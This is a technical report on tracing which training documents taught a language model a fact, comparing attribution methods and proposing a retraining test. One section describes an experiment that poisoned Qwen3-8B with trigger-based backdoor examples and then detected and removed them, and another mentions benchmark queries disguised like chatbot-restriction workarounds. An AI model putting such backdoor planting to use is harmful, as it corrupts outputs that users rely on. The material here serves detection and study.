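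EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55 with both changes, and no other gradient method got above 0.35. BM25 scored 1.00 because the documents for a rule share its property words with the query. Switching the dot product to log-odds moved one document from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th.

A likely reason is that all 50 rules share two answers. Log-odds gradients give most weight to the tokens "Cedar" and "Birch", which appear in every document. In Function Bindings each function has its own value, so finding the answer token nearly identifies the fact. Real facts probably fall between these two cases. The botanist's home town might appear in thousands of documents about other people, and a method that gives most weight to its name would still have to separate those from the two that matter.

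The number of facts also affects some methods. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's standard recall on Function Bindings fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100. The repaired version stayed at 1.00, but a pretraining corpus contains far more than 100 facts.

Rule Routings also suggests that the variety of documents matters a great deal for learning, even when total exposure is about the same. With one document per rule and 200 passes over it, the models chose the right queue 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Three documents with 67 passes each gave 69%, and 50 documents with four passes each gave 96%. Models may therefore fail to learn some facts that have a single source, however often they see it, at least when answering requires applying a rule and not just repeating a value.

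### Fabricated articles and paraphrased sources

BM25 does so well on CATT because function names and property words connect each query to its sources. The FakeWiki benchmark is designed to weaken such shortcuts while keeping encyclopedia-like text. For it, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, in *DataDignity* (2026), wrote 3,537 fabricated Wikipedia-style articles and paraphrases that keep the relevant facts. They also wrote "anti-documents", which cover the same topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. A method that matches topics will rank an anti-document about as highly as the real source.

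The queries come in a plain version and four disguised ones, modelled on the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Across nine open models and all five versions, the best of seven retrieval baselines placed an average of 35.0% of the sources in its top ten. A ranking model that the researchers trained for this task placed 52.2% there. Word matching is clearly less reliable here than on CATT.

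The trained ranker learns from labelled pairs of responses and source articles, with anti-documents among the wrong answers. It learns which article best supports a response, which helps people check answers. But a ranker could pick the best article every time without any information about how the language model acquired the fact.

### Whether the labelled documents taught the model

The same objection applies to all retrieval scores. BM25 would get a perfect score for listing the botanist's two supporting documents even if the model had guessed the birthplace from the surname. The scores also don't measure how much each document mattered, so a page that raised the probability of the answer by 80 percentage points counts the same as one that had no effect.

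In an extreme example from CATT, BM25's recall was 1.00 on Rule Routings with one document per rule, even though the models had learned almost nothing. Yu and colleagues leave this setting out of their main results because attribution scores there would mostly measure noise. Such cases are harder to notice with real facts, since the model may answer correctly for other reasons.

Using invented facts makes it more likely that the documents stating a fact are the ones that caused the model to know it. If no other training data contains the fact and the model answers correctly, those documents must be responsible as a group, unless the model guessed. When only one document states the fact, its label is close to proof that it taught the model the fact. But when 50 do, the labels don't show whether the model needed all of them, learned the fact from the first ten, or could have learned it from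 any five. If only a few made a difference, a method that gave high scores only to those few would have low recall.

For real facts, the only direct check is to remove the labelled documents and retrain the model. On FTRACE, including in DATE-LM's rerun, BM25's retrieval lead over gradient methods largely disappears under this check, because removing the documents that gradient methods rank highest often harms the model's answers more than removing the ones BM25 ranks highest.

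## Removing chosen documents and retraining

In *removal and retraining*, an experimenter deletes the documents that an attribution method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model on the rest, and measures how much worse it answers. The deleted set is small and aimed at particular facts, so nearly all the training data remains. If a document states the fact but the model learned nothing from it, deleting it should make no difference.

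### The first removals on FTRACE

Park and colleagues ran this check in 2023. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on FTRACE's real facts and picked 50 facts that it had newly learned. TRAK's reciprocal rank on retrieval was 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25 and 0.09 for TracIn. They then deleted three different sets of training examples and fine-tuned new models on what remained, averaging over eight models.

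| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 |
| All examples labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12 |

Surprisingly, the models in the third row still gave the right answer 88% of the time with every labelled source removed. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's poor retrieval score was an artefact of the benchmark.

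However, they measured each fall from 100%, because they had picked facts for which the original model answered all 50 questions correctly. Some of those answers probably depended on the random seed, so a new model trained on exactly the same data would miss a few.

Yu and colleagues later measured this loss on their own sample of 50 FTRACE facts. Models retrained with new seeds and nothing removed answered 86% of them correctly. If the 2023 models behaved similarly, the change of seed would explain all of the two smaller falls and all but about 20 points of TRAK's. This correction is rough because the two samples differ, but it doesn't change the order of the three sets. It makes the third row stranger, since removing the labelled examples may have had no effect.

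### A repetition with matched controls

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a model of the same size. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 10.7% to 33.7%, and it newly learned 8,437 facts. They chose their 50 facts from those the model already answered correctly halfway through training, which makes it less likely that a fact was included because of a lucky guess late in training. They also trained eight control models on the full data and compared each retrained model with the control that had the same seed.

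They also had every method delete the same number of examples, because deleting the top 500 for each fact makes the total depend on how much a method's lists overlap. In their runs, that total ranged from 4,800 to 18,200. They instead cycled through the 50 facts, deleting each one's next-ranked example until they reached 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 deletions. The last figure is the number of labelled examples for the 50 facts, only 0.7% of the training set.

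The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns are for the largest number of deletions.

| Examples chosen by | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on other facts of the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4 | 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
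| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 20 | 32 | 46 ± 3 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 3 | 7 | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 11 | 16 | 23 ± 2 | 18% | 7.7 |

Removing every labelled example lowers accuracy by 9 points, so the models still answer about 77% of the questions. Removing the examples found by EK-FAC with both changes lowers accuracy by 46 points, although they include only 28% of the labelled examples. The conflict between retrieval and removal therefore remains even with a better control.

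Most of the improvement comes from log-odds gradients, which restore weight to confidently predicted tokens. At the largest number of deletions, they add 32 points to TRAK's fall, 15 to EK-FAC's and 16 to the dot product's. Keeping only the top ten tokens then changes the result by at most six points in either direction. This token selection mattered much more on CATT, perhaps because FTRACE's examples are short sentences with little irrelevant text to discard.

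One part of the 2023 result did not replicate. Removing the documents chosen by TRAK as published lowers the models' performance by 8 points, compared with 15 for BM25, and removing more of them makes no difference (9, 10 and 8 points). This may well be because Yu and colleagues computed the scores with a single model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The gap between TRAK and BM25 is also within the margin of error, since BM25's result rests on only three seeds. The claim that gradient methods beat BM25 on removal now depends on EK-FAC and the log-odds versions.

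The standard errors in the table cover only variation between seeds on the same 50 facts, and sampling different facts would add more. If the models lost 9% of facts outright and kept the rest, that figure would vary by about 4 points from one sample of 50 to another. A figure of 46% would vary by about 7 points. The difference between 9% and 46% is far too large for sampling to explain, but sampling could explain the difference between 9% and 15%, so it's unclear whether the documents BM25 selects matter more than the labelled examples do.

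These facts are not rare. The 11,522 labelled examples average about 230 per fact, nearly three times the FTRACE average, although a few very common facts may account for many of the examples. Neither experiment tests the effect of removing the only two documents that state a fact, such as a botanist's birthplace.

### Knowledge from before fine-tuning

Perhaps the labelled examples weren't needed because the models had already learned the facts before fine-tuning. A model could have learned a fact and still answered wrongly at that point, and training on any similar sentences might be enough to make it answer correctly.

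The swapped-answer task in DATE-LM gives some idea of how much a model can answer from pretraining. Jiao and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with and without factual examples. The comparison appears to leave out all examples, both true and swapped, about the 20 chosen answers.

| Model | True answer, with examples | True answer, without | Swapped answer, with examples | Swapped answer, without |
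|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 29.3% | 24.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.0% | 51.2% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 85.5% | 43.6% | 1.9% |

Without the examples, the largest model still gives the true answer 85.5% of the time, so an experimenter would learn very little about where this model learned a true fact by removing the fine-tuning sentences that state it. But without the examples, the model almost never gives the swapped answers, which pretraining doesn't supply.

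This makes the swapped answers a better subject for removal. Jiao and colleagues deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each answer and retrained, and report that deleting the examples chosen by attribution methods changed the models' answers most. Each swap has about 60 examples, so roughly 50 remained. Deleting ten would do nothing if any one example were enough to teach the swap. But the training data has equal numbers of examples for the swapped answer and the true one, and the model's answer depends on the balance between them. Each deletion can shift that balance slightly, and additive scores can represent this kind of gradual effect. A rare fact with no competing answer may not work this way.

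But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation on FTRACE. The documents selected with EK-FAC make up 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, and retraining without them lowers accuracy from 86% to 40%. If the model only needed practice at filling gaps in sentences, the other 99.3% should have been enough.

An image experiment by Park and colleagues also suggests that something else is involved. They trained a model from scratch to match photographs with captions, so it had no earlier knowledge to use. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples (less than 0.5% of the data) and retrained ten times. The model's similarity score for the pair fell by 0.36 when TRAK chose the examples, but by only 0.11 when they removed the pair's nearest neighbours in the model's representation. Similarity to the query was again a poor guide to influence. However, the experiment tested captions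 rather than facts, and nobody had labelled any of the training examples as a source for the pair.

Removal is more informative about facts when the experimenter controls all of the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took a sample of trivia questions and deleted every document in C4 that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, about 30% of the corpus. They then pretrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few.

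The first result is good evidence that these documents matter as a group, in contrast to FTRACE. Some of the fall may have other causes, since deleting 30% of a corpus also shortens training and removes much other information about the same people and places. The second result doesn't show that rare sources are unimportant, because the original model seldom answered the rare questions correctly and so had little accuracy to lose.

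An experimenter can avoid this floor by testing only rare facts that the model knows, but this brings back the selection problem from FTRACE in a worse form. Suppose a model learns each single-source fact in only a fifth of training runs, and the experimenter picks 50 facts that one model has learned. Models retrained on the full data with new seeds would answer about 20% of them correctly, not 86%. Removing the sources could then lower accuracy by at most 20 points, even if every source was indispensable. If the fall were measured from 100%, as in 2023, it would look like 100 points, but 80 of those points would come from how the facts were selected.

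### Sources that nobody labelled

FTRACE's labels can also miss indirect support. Park and colleagues point out that a model could combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt" to say which country has the largest pyramid. Neither sentence would have a label for that answer, so both would stay in the training data after the removal.

If the missing sources were mostly plain restatements of the fact, BM25 should find many of them, because they would contain the names of the subject and the answer. Removing the documents it retrieves should then do much more damage than removing the labelled examples. The measured difference is 6 points, with too few seeds to be sure that it is real. Unlabelled restatements are therefore unlikely to explain most of the answers that survive removal. Combinations of sentences are harder to rule out, since one of the sentences may share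 no words with the question.

Later studies using other data found the same problem. Nadkarni and colleagues (2025) found that removing the documents matched to a fact doesn't always prevent a model from learning it. In a cross-lingual study from September 2026, models could still answer questions about many facts after the researchers deleted the sentences containing both the subject and the answer.

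Missed labels matter more for rare facts than the FTRACE numbers might suggest. Missing five documents barely changes the count for a fact with 230 labelled examples, but if a fact has two labelled documents and the labels miss one other, a third of its sources remain after the experimenter believes they are all gone. The model may then answer correctly from the remaining document, which would look like evidence that the two removed documents had no effect on its answer. Using invented facts largely avoids this problem, as does searching for paraphrases and translations before removing documents, though a search can only find the kinds of support that someone thought to look for.

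### Documents that teach a pattern

Third, the model might learn a pattern from sentences about other people and places. In Park and colleagues' example, a model might learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. The sentence about the Bulgarian would be a cause of the answer even though it couldn't be cited as a source for it.

The last column of the 2026 results supports this explanation. Among the other newly learned facts, 5,797 share a relation with one of the 50, such as place of death or native language. Removing the examples that the log-odds methods chose lowered accuracy on these facts by 8 to 15 points. The remaining 2,590 facts involve other relations, and no removal changed accuracy on them by more than 4 points. The damage is concentrated on questions of the same kind, as one would expect if some of the removed examples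 teach the model how to answer that kind of question.

By comparison, removing the labelled examples lowered scores on the other facts of the same relations by only 1.1 points. Yu and colleagues note that the fall on the 50 chosen facts is still about three times the collateral loss. For EK-FAC with both changes, the fall minus the collateral loss is about 32 points.

Those 32 points may overstate the effect of evidence about the chosen facts themselves. Suppose the question is where a composer died, and the answer is Vienna. Log-odds gradients give most weight to answer tokens, so a method that uses them might pick 230 sentences about other people who died in Vienna. Without those sentences, the model would be less inclined to answer "Vienna" to any question about a place of death. It would do worse on the composer's question but barely change on most other facts of the same relation, because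 they have other answers. The average over the relation would then show a small collateral loss, even though no removed sentence mentions the composer.

Comparing the composer with other people who died in Vienna would separate the two effects. If removing the chosen documents made the model's answers about those people worse by the same amount, the method had found documents that support "Vienna" as an answer, rather than the fact that the composer died there. The published averages combine every answer within a relation, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

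If the model answers "Vienna" because so many composers died there, an attribution method should find sentences about other composers, even though those sentences don't help check the answer.

How far this applies to rare facts depends on how easy the answer is to guess. A model can make a fair guess at a native language or a country from patterns, and may have nothing else to use when only one or two documents state the fact. This fits the partial matches that TrackStar found more often for rarer facts. A small town or an exact date of birth is much harder to guess. If a model gives one of those correctly, it probably learned it from a document, and removing that document should have a visible effect because the model is unlikely to guess the answer from patterns.

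### Removing one document at a time

Deleting thousands of examples at once shows that the set matters, but not which examples in it matter. The largest removal on FTRACE would give the same result whether a method ranked the one important document for a fact 1st or 200th. Leave-one-out retraining avoids this problem, but it finds no effect when a fact has several interchangeable sources, so it is mainly a test for facts with exactly one source.

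The main obstacle is noise from retraining. In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh found that this noise often outweighs the influence of a single training example. Some pairs of training and test examples showed a consistent influence, but they were rare. Yu and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to doubt leave-one-out results as a target for attribution methods.

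Averaging over seeds makes the effect of a removal easier to detect, but it takes many training runs. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues measured the effect of 50 removals with 50 paired seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs, including 50 on the full data. If the output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of 50 independent runs has a standard error of 0.2σ, so an effect much smaller than 0.4σ would be hard to detect. Pairing the seeds lowers the error further if two runs with the same seed stay similar after the removal.

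Measuring a document's effect takes far fewer runs than this when the document is the only source of a fact the model learns reliably. Suppose a model learns the fact in 80% of runs with the document and never without it, and the experimenter records whether the answer is right. With five runs of each kind, the expected difference of 0.8 is more than four standard errors from zero. If the model learns the fact in only 20% of runs with the document, the expected difference is about one standard error with five runs of each kind, and 3.5 with 50 of each. The warning about noise is therefore fair for typical pairs of examples, where the effect is tiny, but it's weaker for a birthplace that the model reliably learns from one page and can't otherwise guess.

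All this assumes that the experimenter removes the right document. A small random set of removals will almost never include it. In a corpus of a million documents, 50 random removals have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including the only source of a given fact. A random half of the corpus leaves that source out half the time.

Even when the removed documents happen to include a fact's source, a rank correlation may not show that a method found it. Suppose one of 50 removed documents is the fact's only source and the other 49 have no effect, so the order of their measured effects is random. A method that correctly ranks the source first and gives the other 49 small, arbitrary scores has an expected rank correlation of 0.06 with the measured effects. If it gives the 49 exactly equal scores, the correlation is 0.24. With 50 removals, the standard deviation expected by chance is 0.14, so neither figure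 is clearly different from zero, even though the method could not have done better. A Pearson correlation would be close to 1 if the source's effect is large compared with the noise, but it would depend almost entirely on that one document.

A proposal on an online forum is to train a thousand small models and leave a different example out of each. This uses the models efficiently, because for any one example the other 999 serve as controls. However, only one model shows what happens without that example. Suppose a fact appears in a single example, and models trained on that example learn the fact in 80% of runs. The model trained without it gets a question about the fact wrong, but so do about 200 of the other 999, so its failure is not enough to show that removing the example made a difference.

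With a thousand half-size subsets, about 500 models would lack the source and 500 would have it, which would put the same difference more than 40 standard errors from zero. But the half-size models might not learn the same rare facts as the full model. The thousand nearly complete models don't have that problem, but they would need many more seeds for each removal, and someone would have to choose the removals with particular facts in mind.

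## Designing a retraining test that can detect rare facts

An experimenter can keep nearly all of the training data and still leave each chosen fact out of half the runs by flipping one coin per fact instead of one per document. The test proposed below uses this idea. Some of its parts come from published work, named in the text. The rest, including the calculations, is original to this report, and the design as a whole is untested.

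### One coin per fact

Suppose the training data contains 50 facts whose sources the experimenter knows, with ten facts each at k = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 supporting documents (210 documents in all). Before each training run, the experimenter flips a fair coin for every fact to decide whether to keep or drop all of its supporting documents. The rest of the data stays in every run.

Flipping one coin per fact to keep or remove all of its documents leaves each fact out of about half of the runs, however many documents state it. With half-size random subsets, a fact with ten documents would be missing about once in 1,000 runs. The highest rank correlation that a fact's presence alone can produce returns to 0.87 for all 50 facts. Because the coin flips are independent, the same 100 runs can test every fact. For any one fact, about 50 runs include it and 50 don't, and the other 49 facts vary at random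 in both groups.

Privacy audits, which check how much a trained model reveals about which examples were in its training data, already use this kind of randomisation. The standard approach takes hundreds of training runs, but Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) needed only one in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. They flip a fair coin to include or exclude each of m planted examples, always include the other data, and then guess from the finished model which planted examples it trained on. They show that, for training methods with a formal privacy guarantee, m coin flips in one run are nearly as informative as m separate runs. They also doubt that an inclusion rate other than one half would help, since it would probably lower the signal relative to the noise.

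An audit can use a single run because it estimates one figure for the training method, so it can pool the guesses about all the planted examples. An attribution test needs a result for each fact, so it has to compare runs that include the fact with runs that don't. This takes many runs, but the number of runs hardly grows with the number of facts.

Planted examples can interfere with one another, though. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this in *Detectability without Interference* by choosing examples that point in unrelated directions in the model's internal representation. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) requires that including one planted example rarely changes whether the auditor detects another. Giving each planted fact a different person and a different answer should help. If two invented botanists came from the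 same town, learning about one might make the model more likely to name that town for the other. Including each fact based on an independent coin flip stops such effects from biasing the average difference between runs with and without that fact, but the effects still add noise.

Dropping documents also shortens the training data. Heidari and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed in their arithmetic experiments, so models trained on fewer relations saw each one more often. Replacing the dropped documents with unrelated filler of the same length would avoid this. If the planted documents are a small share of the data, the competition between facts for the model's capacity should barely change either.

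The planted documents should look like the rest of the data, since the model might memorise odd text unusually well. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes how to write such documents by prompting a language model for text that fits the training data but is still unique. In its experiments, Gemma3 12B writes the planted examples for a collection of Enron emails.

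### Wrong documents need coins too

Randomly including or excluding only the supporting documents would leave a serious gap in the test. The attribution method computes its scores from a model trained on all 50 facts, but a document that is in every run adds the same amount to every summed prediction, so its score doesn't affect the result. A method could therefore score thousands of irrelevant pages above the two that state the botanist's birthplace and still get a perfect result.

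To close the gap, the experimenter can flip coins for some of the other documents as well. The best candidates are the ones that the method ranks highest for a query although they don't state the fact, along with lookalikes such as those Yu and colleagues planted. Let a be the total score of the fact's own documents, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the total scores of everything else that has a coin. Across runs, the correlation between the method's prediction and the fact's presence is

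$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If ten irrelevant documents each score as highly as the fact's own documents combined, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.30. If the method instead gives each of the other 49 facts a seventh of that combined score, the correlation falls to 0.71.

Unlike a retrieval benchmark, this test doesn't assume that the other documents have no effect. For example, the page about the other Alemayehu may make "Addis Ababa" more probable. The outputs would then vary with whether that page was in the training subset, and a method that scored the page highly would predict them better.

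The test judges a fact's documents as a group, which may seem unfair to some methods. If ten documents are interchangeable, dropping any one of them changes nothing, so a method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would predict that dropping all ten changes nothing, and would fail. That result seems right if the goal is to find where an answer came from, but it doesn't show that the method estimates leave-one-out effects badly.

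### Telling a fact's documents apart

If a single coin flip includes or excludes all of a fact's documents together, the test can't show which of them mattered. A method that gives all the credit to one of five documents has the same total as a method that divides the credit equally.

To compare the documents, the experimenter can make a second set of runs with a separate coin for each document, weighted towards leaving it out. If any one of the k documents is enough, a share (1 − alpha)^k of the runs lacks the fact. Setting this to one half gives

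alpha = 1 − 2^(−1/k).

The table compares this rate with the usual one half, for a method that gives the k documents equal scores and everything else zero.

| Supporting documents (k) | Rate that leaves the fact out of half the runs | Rank correlation at that rate | Rank correlation at a rate of one half | Runs with a given document, per 100, at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 50 |
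| 2 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.003 | 7 |

Adding scores works well again at these rates because few runs contain more than one or two of the documents. The best additive predictor explains 74% of the variance at k = 5 and 72% at k = 10, compared with 16% and 1% at a rate of one half. Each fact can have its own rate, so one set of runs can again cover all 50 facts.

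The rates also make the effects of single documents large enough to measure. At k = 10, including a given document raises the chance that the model learns the fact by 0.54, compared with 0.002 in half-size subsets. However, only about seven of 100 runs include that document. The measured effect of a useless document would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so 100 runs are only just enough to distinguish it from a useful one. At k = 5, the distinction is easier because the effect is 0.57 and the standard deviation is about 0.15.

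A bigger worry is that these rates assume the model can learn the fact from one document. At k = 10, about 72% of the runs that include the fact have exactly one of its documents. If the model needs three, it will learn the fact in hardly any of the runs. A small pilot could test several rates and choose the one at which about half of the models answer correctly.

Another option is to use subsets of several sizes. In a task with 12 groups of training examples, Heidari and colleagues chose 52 subsets with two groups, 52 with four, and eight of each size from five to eleven groups. Using several sizes is probably safer when the threshold is unknown, but it puts fewer of the runs close to the threshold.

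The relationship between documents may also change during training. Heidari and colleagues divided arithmetic problems with five operators into two random halves and measured how the halves interacted at different stages. Around the point where the model learned to solve them, each half helped more when the other was present. By the end of training, the two halves were partly redundant. A rate that suits the finished model may therefore be wrong for one whose training stops early.

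### Predicting runs without adding scores

Lower rates don't fix additive scores when an answer combines several facts. The earlier question about the botanist's country of birth needs one document from each of two pairs. All six two-document subsets have the same summed score, although two of them fail. A method that predicts the outcome of each subset directly can rank all six correctly.

Retraining results from Heidari and colleagues suggest that adding up scores can also hide the difference between a good predictor and a poor one. On the eight-group task described earlier, an additive model predicted unseen subsets with a rank correlation of 0.341. The best non-additive model had a correlation of 0.755 when it predicted subsets directly, but only 0.403 when its scores were added up. Direct prediction was much weaker with 12 groups, where the best model's correlation was 0.164, compared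 with 0.031 for its summed scores.

More retraining doesn't solve the problem. In a larger task with 24 groups, Heidari and colleagues included each group in a training subset with a probability of one half. Doubling the subsets from 512 to 1,024 reduced the additive model's squared error only from 69% to 67% of the variance in the outcomes, while the error of one of their non-additive models fell from 19% to 7%. That non-additive model was also about twice as accurate at predicting the outcome when all the groups that teach one step are missing, which is much like dropping all the sources of a fact.

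However, these models learn from hundreds of retraining results, whereas the usual attribution methods don't use any. A method could instead recompute its scores for each subset, at a much higher cost. A simpler option is to replace the sum with another rule. Suppose the method gives each document d a weight w_d between 0 and 1, meaning the chance that d alone would teach the model the fact. The predicted chance that a subset S teaches it is then

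$$1 - \prod_{d \in S}(1 - w_d)$$

With five interchangeable documents, each with a weight of 1, the rule predicts the same result whether a subset contains one of them or all five. In half-size subsets, this raises the rank correlation from 0.09 to the ceiling of 0.30. The rule assumes each document works independently, so it would fail on the botanist's country, which needs one document from each pair. Whoever proposes a rule should also commit to it before seeing any retraining results, because it's easy to find one afterwards that fits the noise.

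If a single coin flip decides whether all of a fact's documents are included in a subset, the result for a question about that fact depends mostly on that flip, so adding up scores is fine. Non-additive prediction matters mainly for comparing documents about the same fact and for questions that combine facts.

### What to measure in each model

The loss on a whole response is a poor measure of whether a model knows a birthplace, because most of the response is unrelated to the birthplace. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much attribution depends on which output is measured. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions with written explanations. In one experiment, some training examples taught the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Other examples had the same triggers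 in harmless contexts and kept their correct answers.

Each attribution method was then used to find the harmful examples using four outputs. *Response loss* covers all the tokens in the response, and *explanation loss* covers only the explanation. The *answer logit* is the model's raw score for the answer token, and the *answer margin* is that score minus the highest score among the other choices. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one.

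| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS (another gradient method) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Both answer-based outputs beat response loss for every method. A removal test supports the best result in the table. The fine-tuned model gave the chosen wrong answer to 80.9% of the triggered questions. After Li and colleagues removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest with the answer logit and retrained the model, the rate fell to about 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

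No output was best for every task and method. At finding examples with mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.60 with explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin. On mislabelled images, switching from loss to the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered the score of LiSSA, a version of influence functions, from 0.54 to 0.42.

The experimenter also has to choose which output to record from each retrained model. In these experiments, the output determines which gradient the attribution method uses for the query. Li and colleagues argue that a method's scores should be compared with a reference that measures the same output, since exact rankings can differ between outputs. Recording several outputs takes almost no extra work once the models are trained, but the experimenter should choose the main one in advance.

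For a birthplace, a good main output is the log-probability of the right town minus that of a fixed set of wrong towns. Fixing the set keeps the comparison the same across runs, whereas the strongest wrong answer could change from run to run. The choice between log-probability and log-odds matters less, because one always rises with the other. They give the same ranks when the answer is one token and each subset has one seed.

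The experimenter could also subtract the same difference for similar people who don't appear in the data. If a document makes the model more likely to answer "Vienna" to any question about where a composer died, the subtraction cancels most of that effect. The result is a closer measure of what the model learned about one composer.

### Reporting fact by fact

Results should be reported separately for each k, because an average over all 50 facts would hide the pattern the test is meant to detect. Yu and colleagues already report recall this way, and they check the models' accuracy to confirm that they learned the facts. With 100 runs and ten facts at each k, the average correlation in a group varies by about 0.03 by chance, or somewhat more because all the facts share the same runs.

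The report should give each method's score alongside that of a presence predictor, which outputs 1 if the run includes the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor's score shows how well a method could do on these models, given the noise. A correlation of 0.40 is close to the best possible if the presence predictor gets 0.43, but poor if it gets 0.87. The background data is the same in every run, so a method has little chance of beating the presence predictor by predicting something else.

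If the presence predictor scores near zero for a fact, that fact can't test any attribution method. Either the model failed to learn the fact or it could answer correctly without the fact's documents, and accuracy in the two groups of runs shows which. Such facts need a separate row in the results rather than being averaged in as zeros. Omitting them without saying so would make the set of facts look easier than it was.

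The report also needs an estimate of retraining noise, which requires repeating some subsets. Vary and colleagues show why repeating every subset many times is inefficient. Their error bound shrinks as N^(−1/3) if the experimenter only averages over seeds, even when the N training runs are divided as well as possible. With two seeds per subset and the noise correction, it shrinks as N^(−1/2), so ten times as many runs would cut it by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.2.

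To measure one fact's effect, training on a new subset is usually more useful than repeating an old subset with another seed, because new subsets average over both the seed and the other facts. A few repeats are enough for a rough noise estimate. Heidari and colleagues split 96 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2-7B into 88 different subsets at one seed and two more seeds on each of four subsets. Four repeated subsets are too few for a precise noise estimate, and 20 would be reasonable for the test proposed here.

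### The cost for 50 facts

Let σ be the standard deviation of the output across runs that all include the fact or all lack it. The table shows how many runs it takes to measure the effect of each of the 50 facts with a standard error of 0.2σ.

| Design | Runs without a given fact | Runs with it | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin per fact | About 50 | About 50 | 100 |
| Separate removals, equal numbers | 50 | 50, shared by all facts | 2,550 |
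| Separate removals, most efficient split | 29 | 181, shared by all facts | 1,631 |

The equal-numbers row matches the 2,550 runs that *LoRIF* needed for its 50 removals. Shared coins require about one-sixteenth as many runs as the best version of separate removals, because every run gives information about all 50 facts.

This comparison slightly favours the coin flips, because it leaves out the noise that interference between facts adds only to them. If each of the other 49 facts shifted the output by 0.3σ, the standard error would rise by about 45%, and the same precision would take about 210 runs. Separate removals also measure each fact's effect with all the other facts in place, and they can gain more from paired seeds.

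A hundred runs are more than enough for facts that the model learns reliably. If the model learns a fact in 80% of the runs that include it and in none of the runs that leave it out, the difference in accuracy is about 14 standard errors from zero. If it learns the fact in only 20% of the runs that include it, the difference is still about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Another 100 runs for comparing documents and 20 repeats bring the total to 220, which is realistic for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one.

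### Facts already in the data

The main objection is that the experimenter has to know a fact's sources before flipping a coin to include or exclude them together. The sources of planted facts are easy to know, but planted facts may be unlike natural ones. The model usually learns planted facts in a short fine-tuning run, from documents written for the purpose, and often sees each document many times. A method that correctly traces facts about invented botanists might still fail for real botanists whose pages the model saw once, early in pretraining.

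If the labels for a natural fact miss some of its sources, those sources would stay in every run. The experimenter could detect this because models trained without the labelled documents would still answer correctly, and the presence predictor would score close to zero. The experimenter could then search for paraphrases, translations and pages that imply the fact, add them to the group along with the top documents from every method under test, and rerun the test. Adding documents from only one method would favour that method.

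Another option is to edit the documents instead of dropping them. In half of the runs, every known source would give the botanist's true birthplace, and in the other half, every one would name the same wrong town. Editing keeps the length, topic and most of the wording the same, so a difference in the answers must come from the stated birthplace. It also makes sources that the search missed easier to spot, because some models would keep giving the true answer despite the edits. However, this measures whether a document can change the answer when the sources conflict, which may differ from its effect when they agree.

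The experimenter could also drop the labels and assign coins to the documents that the methods choose. To compare two methods, each query would have one coin for the documents that only the first method ranks highly, one for those that only the second does, and one for those that both do. The experimenter could then use the same runs to compare how much each method's choices affect the answer. This works best if the chosen documents rarely overlap between queries, as they would if every query were about an obscure person and had its own answer. If the answer were "Vienna", the same document could rank highly for dozens of composers, and it would be unclear which coin should decide whether it stays in the training set.
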